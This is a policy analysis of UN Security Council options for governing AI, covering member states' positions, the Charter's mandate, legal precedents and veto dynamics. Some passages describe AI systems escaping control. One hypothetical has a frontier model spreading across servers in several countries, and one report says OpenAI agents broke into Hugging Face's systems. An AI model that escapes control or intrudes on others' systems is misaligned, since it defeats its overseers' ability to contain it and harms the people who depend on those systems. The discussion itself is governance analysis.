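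Russia's argument about other forums is weaker than it looks. Russia cites their slow progress as a reason to wait, but a supporter of Council action could cite it as a reason to look beyond those forums. The failed attempt in Geneva to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons supports the second view. Russia has also been willing to discuss some technology with Council members, since it scheduled an Arria-formula meeting on satellites.

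### The American reversal

In December 2024 the United States wanted the Council to do more about AI than almost any other member did. Secretary of State Antony Blinken told the Council that it had always adapted to the greatest threats, such as terrorism and the spread of nuclear weapons, and had to do the same with AI to meet its responsibility for peace. He said members should use their collective power "to help set, update and eventually enforce international norms on AI". He warned that hackers could use AI to make cyberattacks more destructive, and that faulty algorithms in weapons could start a war by accident. He also asked the other members to condemn malicious uses of AI by anyone.

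The word "enforce" went further than anything the United States was then doing. Most of the measures Blinken described were voluntary. American companies had made safety commitments, the G7 had extended them into a code of conduct for developers, and nearly 60 governments had accepted guidelines on military AI. The main exception was a treaty on AI and human rights, which the United States had signed with the European Union and nine other countries. Blinken did not say how the Council would enforce a norm.

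Nine months later US policy was very different. Michael Kratsios, speaking for the Trump administration, told the Council that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI. He argued that too much regulation stifles innovation and concentrates power, making it more likely that someone will use AI "for tyranny and conquest". In his view, the safer path depended on free citizens, cooperation between political leaders and the sovereignty of nations. He also listed "so-called existential risk" among the "ideological fixations" that he said get in the way of progress.

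Kratsios still described AI as a security matter. He said that its improper use could weaken deterrence and destabilise relations between states, and that American national security systems would meet the standards in American law. He proposed trade as the alternative to international rules, with the United States exporting complete packages of AI technology so that allies could build their own systems on secure American foundations. He encouraged the other Council members to also pursue "dealmaking and diplomacy".

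In September 2026, Kratsios warned against a "drift toward global governance". This sounds milder than the 2025 speech, since he accepted that dialogue will take place, but he still ruled out the outcome that Guterres and several members want. At the same meeting, Altman and Amodei proposed testing standards and incident reporting. These could be compatible with the American position if governments adopted them voluntarily, but would be harder to reconcile with it if an international body supervised them.

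Both the Biden and Trump administrations expected the United States to shape AI worldwide. Blinken said the country had a responsibility to influence how AI develops because it was home to the leading technology companies, and Kratsios wanted American AI to become the "global gold standard". The Biden administration hoped to exert this influence partly through shared norms, whereas the Trump administration relies on exports and agreements with particular countries.

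### China's conditions

China supports a central role for the UN in governing AI, and its support for a Security Council role has grown. In December 2024 its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Council that the UN should be "the main channel for global AI governance", but he did not give the Council a specific role. In September 2025 Ma Zhaoxu, executive vice minister for foreign affairs, called the Council's role in governing AI and managing non-traditional security risks "indispensable".

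Ma told the UN Security Council that China supported exploring uses of AI in peacekeeping and peacebuilding. He also wanted the Council to pay attention to misuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and international criminal networks, and to encourage a joint response. He asked all countries, especially major ones, to be prudent with military AI, and said that lethal autonomous weapons operating without human intervention should not be allowed to emerge. He did not ask the Council to restrict what states or companies may build.

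China's main condition is that no small group of countries should write the rules for everyone else. Fu objected to "small cliques", and to barriers that deny developing countries equal use of new technology because of ideological differences. Ma criticised governments for cutting supply chains, "overstretching the concept of national security" and putting "high fences around a small yard". American officials have used a phrase like the last one to describe their controls on technology exports. China therefore links AI governance to AI access, and a Council text that dealt only with dangers would leave out much of what China wants.

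China has backed its position with its own proposals. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese resolution on helping countries build AI skills and infrastructure. At the 2025 debate China promised 200 training programmes on AI and the digital economy for developing countries, and repeated its proposal for a world AI cooperation organisation. Pakistan praised the resolution, and Belarus told the UN Security Council that it "wholeheartedly" supported the new organisation. These initiatives give China influence over AI governance that does not depend on the Council.

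China and the United States share one specific commitment, that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. At the December 2024 briefing, both Blinken and Fu recalled that Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed to this a month earlier. Guterres asked for the same thing in 2025, as did Guatemala, in broader terms. If the permanent members want to adopt a narrow text, two of them already support this point.

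### States that would rather use the General Assembly

Brazil stated this view most clearly, telling the UN Security Council in 2025 that the General Assembly "remains the appropriate forum for international policymaking in this area", for peace and security as well as civilian uses. Every state has a vote in the Assembly, and Brazil had helped to negotiate its 2024 resolution on military AI. Brazil was open to strict rules. It wanted a human to make the final decision on every military target, and said that an AI error could leave a state legally responsible and individuals guilty of war crimes.

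India made a similar argument about weapons. Its representative told the Council that states should settle arms control questions "in an inclusive and transparent manner within the appropriate forums", and mentioned the Disarmament Commission and the General Assembly. India also warned against stigmatising technologies and against restricting access to technologies that countries need for development.

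Governments' fear of securitisation mostly takes the form of this worry about access. Securitisation means treating a subject as a security threat, which moves it from ordinary politics to security bodies and exceptional measures. If the Council came to see AI mainly as a danger, the natural responses would include export controls and sanctions, which would most affect countries that import their AI. Indonesia told the Council that global governance "must not limit access to AI". Venezuela wanted cooperation with "no space for so-called sanctions".

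In many speeches, governments demanded to take part in decisions about AI rather than let fifteen states decide for all. Kenya said developing countries had to be "co-authors, not mere rule takers" in the new order around AI. The Maldives warned that if small island states were absent, the rules would not reflect their circumstances. Algeria, then a Council member, asked in 2024 for expert mechanisms in which developing countries would be "equal architects" rather than observers.

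Egypt's position is less clear. It shares the concern about technological gaps and wants a framework for military AI "under the auspices of the UN", which could mean either the Security Council or the General Assembly. In its statement to the Security Council, Egypt did not oppose a role for the Council or complain about rule-making by fifteen members. It referred to destruction in Gaza and to the risk that nobody would be accountable when machines helped to choose targets.

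Developing countries do not generally oppose Security Council involvement in AI, so Russia's claim to speak for states that the Council excludes is only partly right. Burundi said the Council had "full legitimacy to address this issue". The Philippines said the Council had a "distinct capability" to adopt measures against the exploitation of AI, and Sierra Leone described the Council's role as critical. Even Venezuela, which dislikes sanctions, thought the Council was essential for stopping AI from becoming a tool of hegemony.

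### Objections to the forum and to control

| Government | View of the Council as a forum | View of international control of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Slovenia, Greece, South Korea | Want it to do more | In favour |
| France | In favour, where it adds something to work elsewhere | In favour |
| United States, 2024 | Wanted it to help set and enforce norms | In favour of shared norms, mostly voluntary |
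| United States, 2025–2026 | Takes part in discussions | Against |
| China | In favour, for a limited set of tasks | In favour under the UN, against rules written by a small group |
| Russia | Against, for AI as a general subject | Open to agreements among all states |
| Brazil | Prefers the General Assembly for making policy | In favour, including strict rules on military AI |
| India | Prefers inclusive disarmament bodies for arms control | In favour of appropriate rules, against restricting access for development |
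| Egypt | Did not object in 2025 | In favour of a UN framework for military AI |

Russia and the United States, the two permanent members that cause the Council most difficulty, disagree with each other. In a 2025 debate, Russia accepted that an AI race could threaten humanity but said the Council was the wrong place to deal with it. The United States did not question the forum, but it dismissed talk of existential risk and rejected centralised control. It might accept a weak text that only encouraged discussion, though Russia might still object. Russia might accept a treaty negotiated by every state, which the United States would probably oppose if it created an international body with authority over AI.

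### Five questions that divide them

Estonia told the UN Security Council that it should recognise AI as "integral to its core mandate". Russia takes nearly the opposite view, but it objects to AI as a general theme, and a particular attack that used AI would be a different case. Slovenia's earlier suggestion of raising AI within existing country situations might therefore meet less resistance than a new agenda item on AI.

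Governments that prefer the General Assembly want every state to have a vote, but the Assembly can generally only make recommendations, which are not legally binding. Singapore tried to avoid choosing between the two bodies by asking the Security Council to work with the Assembly "in a complementary way". That would not settle which body should act if they disagreed.

Experts who briefed the Council have disagreed about whether AI can be controlled. In 2024 Yann LeCun told the Council that there was no evidence that current AI posed an existential risk, and that he expected future superintelligent systems to "remain under our control". In 2025 Yoshua Bengio told it that scientists did not know how to reliably control even existing systems, and that AI could eventually escape human control permanently. Governments may need help to judge between such claims. Burundi asked for an international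 expert mechanism on AI risks to peace, and Sierra Leone wanted a worldwide survey of how armed forces use AI, because it saw a "clear lack of empirical data".

Sanctions of the kind Lithuania proposed would require the Council to establish who had misused AI. Blinken warned that AI could make cyberattacks "harder to trace", and governments already accuse each other without waiting for an inquiry. Pakistan told the Council that, in its recent conflict with India, one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous loitering munitions, which circle an area before striking, against another. India replied by accusing a neighbour of sponsoring terrorism, and Pakistan asked to speak again at the end of the debate to answer "unfounded accusations".

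France, Mexico and Switzerland want the Council to avoid repeating work done elsewhere, but governments disagree about which body should lead. Brazil would leave policy to the General Assembly. Canada called the Council "uniquely positioned" to affirm how international law applies to AI, and said its conclusions could guide the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. The Assembly created both, so its members might not welcome direction from the Council, where most of them have no seat.

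## Whether AI falls within the Council's mandate

Russia's complaint that AI as a general theme does not fit the Council's mandate is partly a legal claim. Its strength depends on whether the Council is debating AI, responding to a particular incident or writing rules for every state. The Council has the most legal freedom to discuss AI, considerable freedom to act on a particular situation, and the least to set general rules. Governments often fail to distinguish between these activities. Russia, for instance, objects to debates on AI partly because it fears that Western members will use the Council to write universal standards.

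### A charter that names no weapons

Article 24(1) of the Charter, which gives the Council its responsibility for peace and security, does not mention any weapon or technology. Security Council Report describes the Charter as "technology-neutral", because its main provisions on peace and security concern effects rather than means. Article 2(4), for example, prohibits the threat or use of force against another state, whatever the method.

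The leading judicial authority is the International Court of Justice's 1996 advisory opinion, *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*. The General Assembly had asked the Court whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons, according to the United Nations' case summary of the same title. Governments signed the Charter three weeks before the first nuclear test, so few of its drafters can have had such weapons in mind. The Court nevertheless found that the Charter's rules on force apply "to any use of force, regardless of the weapons employed". By the same reasoning, they apply when an AI system selects the targets or runs a cyberattack.

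States have since taken a similar view of newer technologies. They affirmed in a series of UN reports, adopted by consensus, that the Charter applies to what states do in cyberspace. In its 2024 resolution on military AI, the General Assembly likewise assumed that the Charter applies to AI capabilities throughout their life cycle.

This does not fully answer Russia's argument. The Court was interpreting the rules on the use of force, not the limits of the Council's mandate. Its reasoning means that an attacker cannot avoid the Charter's rules by using AI, but it does not make AI itself a threat to peace. Russia could accept this reasoning and still argue that a general-purpose technology is neither a dispute nor an attack.

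### Discussing AI

In *COVID-19 and the Scope of the UN Security Council's Mandate*, Pobjie (2021) distinguishes three levels of Council power. The broadest, Article 24(1), covers anything that endangers international peace and security. Investigations under Article 34 and measures under Chapter VII are narrower, and each has its own conditions. The Council needs only Article 24(1) to debate AI.

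Pobjie argues that Article 24(1) limits even this broad power by restricting what the Council may put on its agenda, and notes that members have disputed whether HIV/AIDS and climate change belonged there. Russia is making the same kind of objection to putting AI on the agenda.

The Council's practice now counts against that objection. The Council has held five formal meetings on AI, and Security Council Report interprets the Swiss presidential statement of October 2024 as showing that members, including the permanent five, agree that scientific developments belong in the Council when they affect peace and security. It is therefore hard to argue that AI never affects peace and security, though Russia can still argue that a particular debate on AI lacks that connection.

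Debates may also have some legal effect even when the Council adopts nothing. Customary international law comes from what states consistently do and accept as legally required. The NYU Center on International Cooperation argues that states help to form it when they repeat ideas such as "meaningful human control" in Council debates, Assembly resolutions and UN reports. A government that opposes such ideas becoming law therefore has some reason to object even to a meeting at which the Council decides nothing.

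### What counts as a threat

The Charter does not define a "threat to the peace". In 1995, Duško Tadić, a defendant at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, argued that the Council had no power to create the tribunal. The appeals judges called a threat to the peace "more of a political concept" than aggression, but said the Council's discretion was not "totally unfettered" and had to stay within the Charter's purposes and principles. The jurist Hans Kelsen had written in 1950 that deciding what counted as a threat was completely up to the Council. Pobjie notes that lawyers still disagree about whether courts can review the Council's decision.

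The Council could therefore call an AI incident a threat to the peace on fairly weak evidence, if it had the votes. It could also decline to do so after a disaster, and nobody could compel it to reverse that decision.

The wording of a finding can also matter. Pobjie distinguishes a "threat to the peace", the phrase in Article 39, from the broader "threat to international peace and security". On this reading, the Article 39 phrase implies a more likely and more serious danger, and only that finding allows the Council to act under Chapter VII. A future resolution could therefore call AI a threat to international peace and security without requiring states to do anything. However, the Council has not used the phrases consistently, since its resolutions on Somalia in 1992 and Rwanda in 1994 used the broader one and still took Chapter VII measures.

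### Ebola and COVID-19

The Council's resolutions on disease show that it can act on dangers that are neither military nor deliberate. In September 2014 it unanimously adopted resolution 2177, which determined that the "unprecedented extent" of the Ebola outbreak in Africa was a threat to international peace and security. According to The Global Observatory, this was the first time the Council had called a health issue such a threat, and a record 134 countries co-sponsored the resolution.

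The United Nations' *With Spread of Ebola Outpacing Response, Security Council Adopts Resolution 2177 (2014)* (2014) gives the full text of the resolution, including the Council's explanation of how a virus could threaten peace. Members said the outbreak was undermining the stability of the worst-affected countries and might lead to civil unrest. The presidents of Liberia, Sierra Leone and Guinea had already asked for a coordinated international response, so the Council was not overriding their governments.

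In the resolution, the Council urged states to send medical experts and called on them to lift travel restrictions, but it did not cite Chapter VII or order states to do anything. It also called on airlines and shipping companies to maintain their links with the region, which is a useful precedent if it ever wants to address AI companies directly. Its finding of a threat to peace covered only that outbreak, at the scale it had reached, and not epidemics in general.

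The Council was more cautious about COVID-19. In resolution 2532, which all fifteen members supported on 1 July 2020, it said only that the extent of the pandemic was "likely to endanger" international peace and security, which is the language of Chapter VI (UN Security Council, *Letter dated 1 July 2020 from the President of the Security Council*, 2020). It demanded an immediate end to hostilities in every conflict on its agenda, with an exception for operations against listed terrorist groups, and called for a humanitarian pause of at least 90 days. It did not require states to do anything about the virus itself, such as testing people or sharing data.

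Lawyers disagree about whether the ceasefire demand was binding. *Security Council Resolution 2532 (2020) on COVID-19*, a commentary from the European Society of International Law, treats it as a recommendation under Chapter VI. Pobjie thinks it could be binding, because the International Court of Justice accepted in 1971 that the Council has implied powers under Article 24 and can bind states outside Chapter VII. If that is right, the Council could order states to share information about an AI incident without first finding a threat to the peace, although it could not impose sanctions this way. But a government that disliked the order would have a credible legal argument that it was only a recommendation.

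The Council handled the problem differently in two less prominent health resolutions. In 2011 it addressed HIV/AIDS without calling the disease a threat, and merely recalled its responsibility for peace. In 2018, when Ebola broke out in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the Council recalled its earlier finding that the situation in the country threatened peace in the region. The 2018 approach would suit AI well. If one side in a war already on the agenda used AI to attack civilians, the Council could act on the war without a finding about AI.

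These precedents show more about what can cause a threat than about what the Council can do in response. They also concern emergencies that were already well under way. Ebola cases were doubling every three weeks when the Council met in 2014. The COVID-19 resolution came 100 days after Guterres called for a global ceasefire, a delay caused mostly by disagreement between China and the United States. Both resolutions are weak precedents for binding measures against a danger that has not yet materialised.

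### Rules for every state

Supporters of Council action on AI usually look to counter-terrorism for a precedent. Until 2001 the Council tied its binding measures to particular conflicts. Marschik (2005), in *The Security Council as World Legislator?*, argues that this was true even of its more unusual work in the 1990s, such as setting up war crimes tribunals and administering territories. Resolution 1373, adopted weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, instead created what Marschik calls "general and abstract obligations". Every state had to make it a crime to finance terrorism and freeze terrorists' assets, even if it had no connection to the attacks.

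Resolution 1540, from April 2004, is the closer precedent for AI because it deals with the spread of dangerous technology (full text in United Nations, *Security Council Decides All States Shall Act to Prevent Proliferation*, 2004). Acting under Chapter VII, the Council affirmed that the proliferation of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons is a threat to international peace and security. It prohibited states from supporting non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, that try to obtain these weapons. It also required every state to pass and enforce laws against such attempts, and to control related materials through secure storage, border checks and export rules. It gave states six months to report on their progress to a new committee of Council members.

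No particular attack prompted the resolution, and the British ambassador argued that states "should not have to wait for such a tragedy in order to act", according to the record of the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting* (2004). As evidence of the danger, Britain cited the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo metro, the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States, al-Qaeda's experiments with chemicals and toxins, and Osama bin Laden's statement that obtaining nuclear weapons was a "duty". Anyone proposing similar rules for AI would want comparable evidence.

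Pakistan, then an elected member, made the most thorough case against the draft. It argued that the danger "may be real, but it is not imminent" and therefore did not meet the test in Article 39. It doubted that the Council could prescribe laws that national parliaments had not freely accepted. It also thought a body where five nuclear powers hold vetoes was a poor choice to oversee non-proliferation, and feared that the reference to Chapter VII could later justify the use of force.

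Algeria agreed that the Charter gives the Council no mandate "to legislate on behalf of the international community". But it supported the draft's aim, because the danger was urgent and no treaty fully covered it. It said the Council was acting in an exceptional manner, and wanted states to negotiate a treaty in parallel.

Supporters of the draft gave the UN Security Council several answers. Spain accepted that the Council was "legislating for the entire international community" and said it should therefore consult other states and preferably act by consensus. France pointed out that the Council was only setting goals, and that each state would choose its own penalties and regulations. Britain said any enforcement would need a new Council decision. It also argued that only the Council could act fast enough, since nobody knew how long treaty talks would take or whether they would succeed.

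Russia helped initiate the draft. It now argues that a body of fifteen cannot deal with a global issue like AI on everyone's behalf, which is close to what Pakistan said in 2004. Russia could still be right about AI, but its role in the draft suggests that it does not object to general rules as such.

The Council adopted resolution 1540 by fifteen votes to none after the sponsors had revised it three times. Pakistan voted in favour, relying on the sponsors' assurance that the resolution would only address a gap in international law, but said the Council "cannot legislate for the world". The precedent is weaker than the unanimous vote suggests, because at least one member accepted the rules without accepting that the Council can legislate for all states.

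Legal scholars have not resolved the question either. Rosand (2004), in *The Security Council As "Global Legislator"*, argues that the Charter has evolved to let the Council legislate in some circumstances, but wants safeguards to keep its actions acceptable to most states. *Legislator of Last Resort* (2007), from the international law blog Opinio Juris, defends resolution 1540 more narrowly, arguing that non-proliferation is a well-defined area closely linked to peace and security. Wang (2025), in *"Legislative Power" of the United Nations Security Council*, denies that the Council has legislative power but still considers these resolutions binding. Wang also finds that the Council has largely avoided adopting more of them over the past decade.

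Ezra separates arguments about whether the Council has the authority to legislate from arguments about whether it should. Much of what governments now say about AI concerns the second question. Brazil's preference for the General Assembly, for example, is mainly about who ought to make policy, and would be reasonable even if the Council had every legal power it needed.

General rules on AI would be harder to defend than resolution 1540 was. In 2004 its sponsors could say that it filled a gap between existing treaties on a small set of weapons and that it targeted non-state actors. Most uses of AI are lawful, and no treaty with near-universal membership restricts its development, so the Council would have little existing treaty law to supplement. An order to stop terrorists from using AI to build biological weapons would be a modest extension of resolution 1540. A licensing system for frontier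 AI would be a much larger step, and the closer a proposal modelled on resolution 1540 comes to such a system, the weaker its legal case becomes.

### Three hypothetical cases

**An armed group uses AI to work towards a biological weapon.** Suppose the group relies on a commercial AI model, and police in a neighbouring country catch it by finding its laboratory. The Council could investigate under Article 34 if the discovery might cause friction between states, for instance if one government suspected another of sheltering the group. It might not need to investigate, since it has already affirmed in resolution 1540 that the proliferation of biological weapons is a threat to international peace and security. An Article 39 determination would be fairly routine and would not have to mention AI. Under Article 41, the Council could freeze the group's assets, ban its members from travelling, and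 order states to cut off its access to laboratory equipment and AI services.

Resolution 1540 applies less clearly to the company that supplied the model. It requires states to outlaw assistance to such projects, but a company that sold access without knowing what the buyer intended may not have committed any offence. States must also control "related materials". A footnote extends this term to technology, but only if relevant treaties and arrangements cover it or it is on a national control list. A state that has not listed AI models could therefore argue that the resolution does not require it to control them. The Council would need a new decision to make that requirement clear.

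If a state used AI to run a cyberattack on a neighbouring country's power grid and left much of that country without electricity, the case would easily fall within Article 34. Security Council Report suggests that the article could cover disagreements between states over who carried out a cyber operation, how the law classifies it, or what its effects were.

The Article 39 determination would depend mostly on the damage, and little on whether software or an officer chose which substations to hit. Members might treat an hour-long outage as a dispute for the two states to settle, while a two-week winter blackout that killed hospital patients would be a strong candidate for a threat to the peace or worse. Some members might even call the longer blackout aggression, since the General Assembly's definition includes the use of "any weapons" by a state against another's territory.

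Under Article 41 the Council could sanction the officials responsible and the companies that supplied them, or order states to interrupt the attacker's communications. Article 42 is less clear. It refers to action by "air, sea, or land forces", but some lawyers argue that its purpose would also allow the Council to authorise forcible cyber operations. In this case the mandate would probably be a much smaller obstacle than the veto or the difficulty of proving who was responsible.

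Suppose a company loses control of a frontier model, which spreads to servers in several countries and disrupts hospitals. Article 34 could apply even without a hostile state, because it covers "any situation which might lead to international friction". If the affected governments blamed the company's home country, that would probably be enough for the Council to investigate.

An Article 39 determination is possible but less certain. The Ebola resolution is the best precedent for a danger that nobody intended, but the Council based its finding of a threat to the peace on the outbreak's "unprecedented extent". The July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems was nowhere near that scale, and disruption at a few hospitals would not be either. A system spreading through power, water and payment networks in dozens of countries might well reach it. The best time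 to contain such a system would be early, when the case for calling it a threat to the peace would be weakest.

Opinio Juris' *Will the UN Security Council Act on COVID-19?* (2020) points out that the Council can order warring states to stand down but cannot order a virus to do so. It could not order an AI system to stop either, but it could require states to disconnect infected servers, make the company hand over technical information, and let foreign engineers help.

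Article 41 would allow some of this, since it lists interrupting communications among its measures. The Council normally uses the article to pressure those responsible for a threat, whereas this use would be closer to a quarantine. The legal argument for it is reasonable, because the article lets the Council choose non-military measures to carry out its decisions, and the Council could decide that states must contain the system. Some of the burden would fall on countries whose only involvement was hosting the servers. The Council has placed burdens on uninvolved countries before. In 2004, the Philippines told the Council that it did not produce weapons of mass destruction, but that the rules on them would bind it just as they bound the countries that did.

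### What would settle the dispute

The General Assembly or the Council could ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on AI, as the Assembly did on nuclear weapons. That opinion took 19 months, a long time in AI development, and advisory opinions are not binding. The Court might clarify the limits of the Council's mandate, but it could not decide in advance whether a future incident would threaten the peace.

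The Council's practice is more likely to settle the matter. Pobjie argues that the Council's resolutions count as evidence of what the Charter means, and that its texts on disease have broadened the accepted meaning of "international peace and security". This process is already well advanced for discussion of AI, since the Council has held meetings on the subject. Russia could still try to stop a particular meeting through a procedural vote, but even if it won, the earlier meetings would still count as practice.

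For action on a particular situation, the decisive step would be a Council finding about a real incident in which AI played a central part, followed by general acceptance from other states. A terrorist plot involving biological weapons would be the easiest place to start, since members already agree on most of the law. A loss-of-control incident would be a better test of the mandate, because it would show whether the Council's reasoning on Ebola extends to a man-made system. (Members could avoid the question by disagreeing about the facts instead.)

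Any general rules the Council adopted would probably remain controversial. It adopted resolution 1540 unanimously, yet lawyers still argue about it more than two decades later. But wide consultation would help. More than a quarter of the UN's members asked to speak in the open debate on resolution 1540, six days before the vote, and China said then that new non-proliferation rules should rest on "universal participation by all countries". It now says something similar about AI. A treaty would deal with the objection most completely, because every state it bound would have consented, but it would take the longest and would not bind countries that stayed out.

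## How the veto and the search for consensus limit action

Even where the Council clearly has the legal power to act on AI, it needs the votes. A resolution or a presidential statement is much easier to block than a meeting, which is a large part of why the Council has met at least eight times about AI without adopting a resolution on it.

### The arithmetic of four decisions

| Decision | What it needs | Smallest group that can stop it |
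|---|---|---|
| Holding a meeting | Nine votes | Seven members |
| Adding an agenda item | Nine votes | Seven members |
| Issuing a presidential statement | Acceptance by all fifteen | Any one member |
| Adopting a resolution | Nine votes and no permanent member against | One permanent member, or any seven members |

Suppose Latvia asked for a meeting about an AI incident and Russia objected. The meeting would still go ahead if nine of the remaining fourteen members voted for it. If China and the United States also objected, it would need nine of the remaining twelve. Even if all five permanent members were opposed, the votes of nine of the ten elected members would be enough.

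On 31 January 2022, Russia forced a vote on whether to hold a public meeting about its troops near Ukraine. Russia lost by ten votes to two, with three abstentions, and the meeting went ahead. In March 2018, a proposal to hear the UN human rights chief on Syria got eight votes and failed. China and Russia voted against it, but a yes from any of the three elected members that abstained would have been enough. A government that wants a meeting on AI should therefore probably focus on persuading hesitant elected members rather than Russia or the United States.

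Adding AI to the agenda would take the same nine votes, but the NYU Center on International Cooperation argues that the permanent members would first have to agree on a new item and are too divided to do so. This is a political judgement, since the voting rules don't require such agreement. Members could add the item over the objections of permanent members and hold meetings on it, but any permanent member they outvoted could still block resolutions and presidential statements.

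The Council's experience with small arms suggests that putting a subject on the agenda helps only to a limited extent. The Netherlands established "Small arms" as a formal agenda item in 1999, and the Council had adopted six presidential statements on the subject by 2007, according to Security Council Report. It adopted its first resolution on small arms only in 2013.

A resolution on AI could pass without the support of all five permanent members, because abstentions do not count as vetoes. If Russia and the United States both disliked a draft but abstained, nine of the other thirteen members could adopt it. Sponsors often aim for this outcome, which requires a text mild enough that no permanent member thinks it worth vetoing.

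### Who decides what is procedural

The voting rules leave open who decides whether a matter is procedural. In June 1945, the four powers sponsoring the conference that wrote the Charter (China, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States) accepted in a joint statement that no single member could prevent the Council from discussing a dispute. But they said that if members disagreed about whether a matter was procedural, any permanent member could veto the decision on that question.

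This made a "double veto" possible. A permanent member could first vote down the claim that a proposal was procedural, and then the proposal itself. The Soviet Union did this in 1948 to stop a subcommittee from hearing evidence about the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia.

Other members got around the double veto by relying on the Council's president, whose rulings stand unless the Council overturns them. In 1950 the Nationalist government, which then held China's seat, tried to use a double veto to block an invitation for the communist government in Beijing to join a debate on Taiwan. The British president ruled that the invitation was procedural, and the ruling stood. In 1959 a similar ruling by an Italian president, made over Soviet objections, let the Council create a subcommittee on Laos.

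Practice on meetings, agenda items and speakers is now settled, so the old argument over whether a decision is procedural or substantive would matter most if members proposed a committee or expert panel on AI. Sponsors could cite the Laos case and hope the Council's president agreed with them. Opponents could reply that creating a panel with the power to investigate is a substantive decision, and the 1945 statement supports them, since it treated investigations as subject to the veto. Even if the sponsors won, a panel on frontier AI might be of little use, because it would need information from American and Chinese companies, and neither government would be likely to help a body it considered illegal.

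### Drafts that never reach a vote

No draft resolution on AI is known to have reached a vote, so no permanent member is known to have vetoed one. The veto may still have had an effect.

A sponsor normally sounds out the permanent members before putting a resolution to a vote. If one of them threatens a veto, the sponsor can weaken the text, call the vote anyway or give up. Calling the vote means asking friendly governments to antagonize a permanent member over a resolution that is expected to fail, and it leaves a recorded defeat that opponents can cite later. An elected member has only two years on the Council and usually has other priorities, so giving up is often the sensible choice.

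In 2020 Germany prepared a resolution on climate and security but never called a vote, because it expected the first Trump administration to veto it. Cases like this make the veto's influence hard to measure. A vetoed draft has a document number and a voting record, but a sponsor may drop an idea after a few private conversations without anyone outside the Council hearing about it.

The closest known case to AI is a draft presidential statement on cybersecurity, which Estonia discussed with the other members one by one after the Council's first open debate on the subject in June 2021. According to Security Council Report, the draft expressed concern about malicious use of information technology and called for cooperation to reduce the risks. It also noted that existing international law applies to states' use of this technology, and recognised the General Assembly's work in this area.

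Members generally supported these aims but disagreed about the language on international law. Some also worried that a Council text could pre-empt or interfere with talks in the Assembly. Estonia dropped the draft.

The disagreement over law arose even though all five permanent members had already accepted elsewhere in the UN that international law applies in cyberspace. Russia has argued that the law's application "should not be automatic", because attackers are hard to identify and their operations easily cross borders. It could therefore accept the general principle and still object to a Council text that others might use to justify a response to a particular attack. A statement on AI and international law would probably run into the same problem.

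Estonia's draft needed the consent of all fifteen members, so it could be blocked without a veto. Security Council Report does not name the members that objected. Estonia could have proposed a resolution instead and outvoted them if they were all elected members. If any of them was a permanent member, a resolution would have helped only if that member was willing to abstain.

### What members cut from the Swiss statement

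Switzerland had more success with its presidential statement on science in October 2024, but only after members removed most of its practical content. Security Council Report's *Briefing on "Anticipating the Impact of Scientific Developments"* (2024) gives the fullest account of the negotiations. Switzerland circulated its first draft on 4 October, held one meeting in person and continued the negotiations by email. Members objected three times under the silence procedure before accepting a revised text on 21 October, the day of the briefing.

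The most important deletion was a paragraph that would have invited the Secretary-General to consider scientific advances when analysing conflicts and planning missions, and to brief the Council on them every year. Switzerland also suggested that he cover them in his reports on situations already on the agenda. It removed the paragraph at one member's request. A year later, Slovenia asked for similar regular briefings on AI.

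Members removed references to international humanitarian law, human rights law and the responsible and ethical use of science after another request from a single member. The final text kept a general reference to international law, including the Charter. Members also dropped language on expert advice, partnerships with scientists and the need to anticipate scientific developments, although the meeting's title included the word "anticipating".

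Switzerland also added language that several members wanted on closing scientific divides between countries, including through training and voluntary technology transfers. At one member's request, it added an acknowledgement of the General Assembly's work. These changes address the two concerns about AI that developing countries and Russia have raised most often, which are access to technology and the Council intruding on work done elsewhere.

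The objectors have not been named, and it is not clear whether the same member requested both deletions. The requests did not necessarily come from Russia, or even from a permanent member, since a small country on a two-year term could have had the annual briefing removed as easily as a great power.

The need for unanimity is a particular problem for AI because the subject is so broad. In the 2025 debate, governments raised issues including disinformation, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, online extremism and unequal access to technology. The Stimson Center concluded that the Council would need to refine its focus to do more. A statement covering all these issues would give every member something to object to, but a narrow one would disappoint the governments whose main concern it left out.

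Similar cuts can happen without any veto. The 13 September 2024 draft of the Pact for the Future, a broad political agreement among UN members, still contained a separate action point on the misuse of digital technologies. It called on states to refrain from unlawful cyber operations that intentionally damage critical infrastructure, and to address the risks of military AI throughout its life cycle. Negotiators removed the whole action point before the General Assembly adopted the Pact at the Summit of the Future on 22 September. They kept only a general commitment to seize the opportunities of new technologies and address the risks of their misuse.

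The Assembly can outvote a government that blocks consensus. When Russia tried to amend the Pact on the day of its adoption, 143 states voted to set the amendment aside and seven voted against. Negotiators in the Assembly seek consensus because it gives a text more weight, but they can vote if they have to, whereas Council members can issue a presidential statement only by consensus.

### Two drafts that Russia vetoed

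Two vetoes on other general subjects suggest that a resolution on AI could also be vetoed. The table also includes a Russian draft that failed without a veto.

| Draft and date | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate and security, 13 December 2021 | 12 | 2 (India, Russia) | 1 (China) |
| Weapons of mass destruction in outer space, 24 April 2024 | 13 | 1 (Russia) | 1 (China) |
| Russian draft on all weapons in outer space, 20 May 2024 | 7 | 7 | 1 (Switzerland) |

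Ireland and Niger proposed the climate resolution, with more than 110 co-sponsors. They wanted the Secretary-General to build climate risks into the UN's conflict prevention work and report to the Council on them. The draft contained no sanctions or limits on emissions. Russia argued that it would turn a scientific and economic issue into a political one, and India said climate change belonged in the UN climate talks, where every state takes part. Russia now makes much the same argument about AI, so it might well veto even a resolution that only asked for information.

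The United States and Japan proposed the space resolution two months after American officials said that Russia was developing an anti-satellite weapon. Russia denied that it planned to put nuclear weapons in space. The sponsors wanted the Council to reaffirm the 1967 Outer Space Treaty's ban on weapons of mass destruction in orbit and to urge states not to develop such weapons for use there. Russia was already bound by the treaty, but it said the draft was too narrow and dismissed it as a political manoeuvre.

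Russia and China tried to extend the draft to all weapons in space, but their amendment got only seven votes. Russia's own draft failed by the same margin a month later. The United States voted against it, but its vote did not count as a veto because the draft would have failed anyway.

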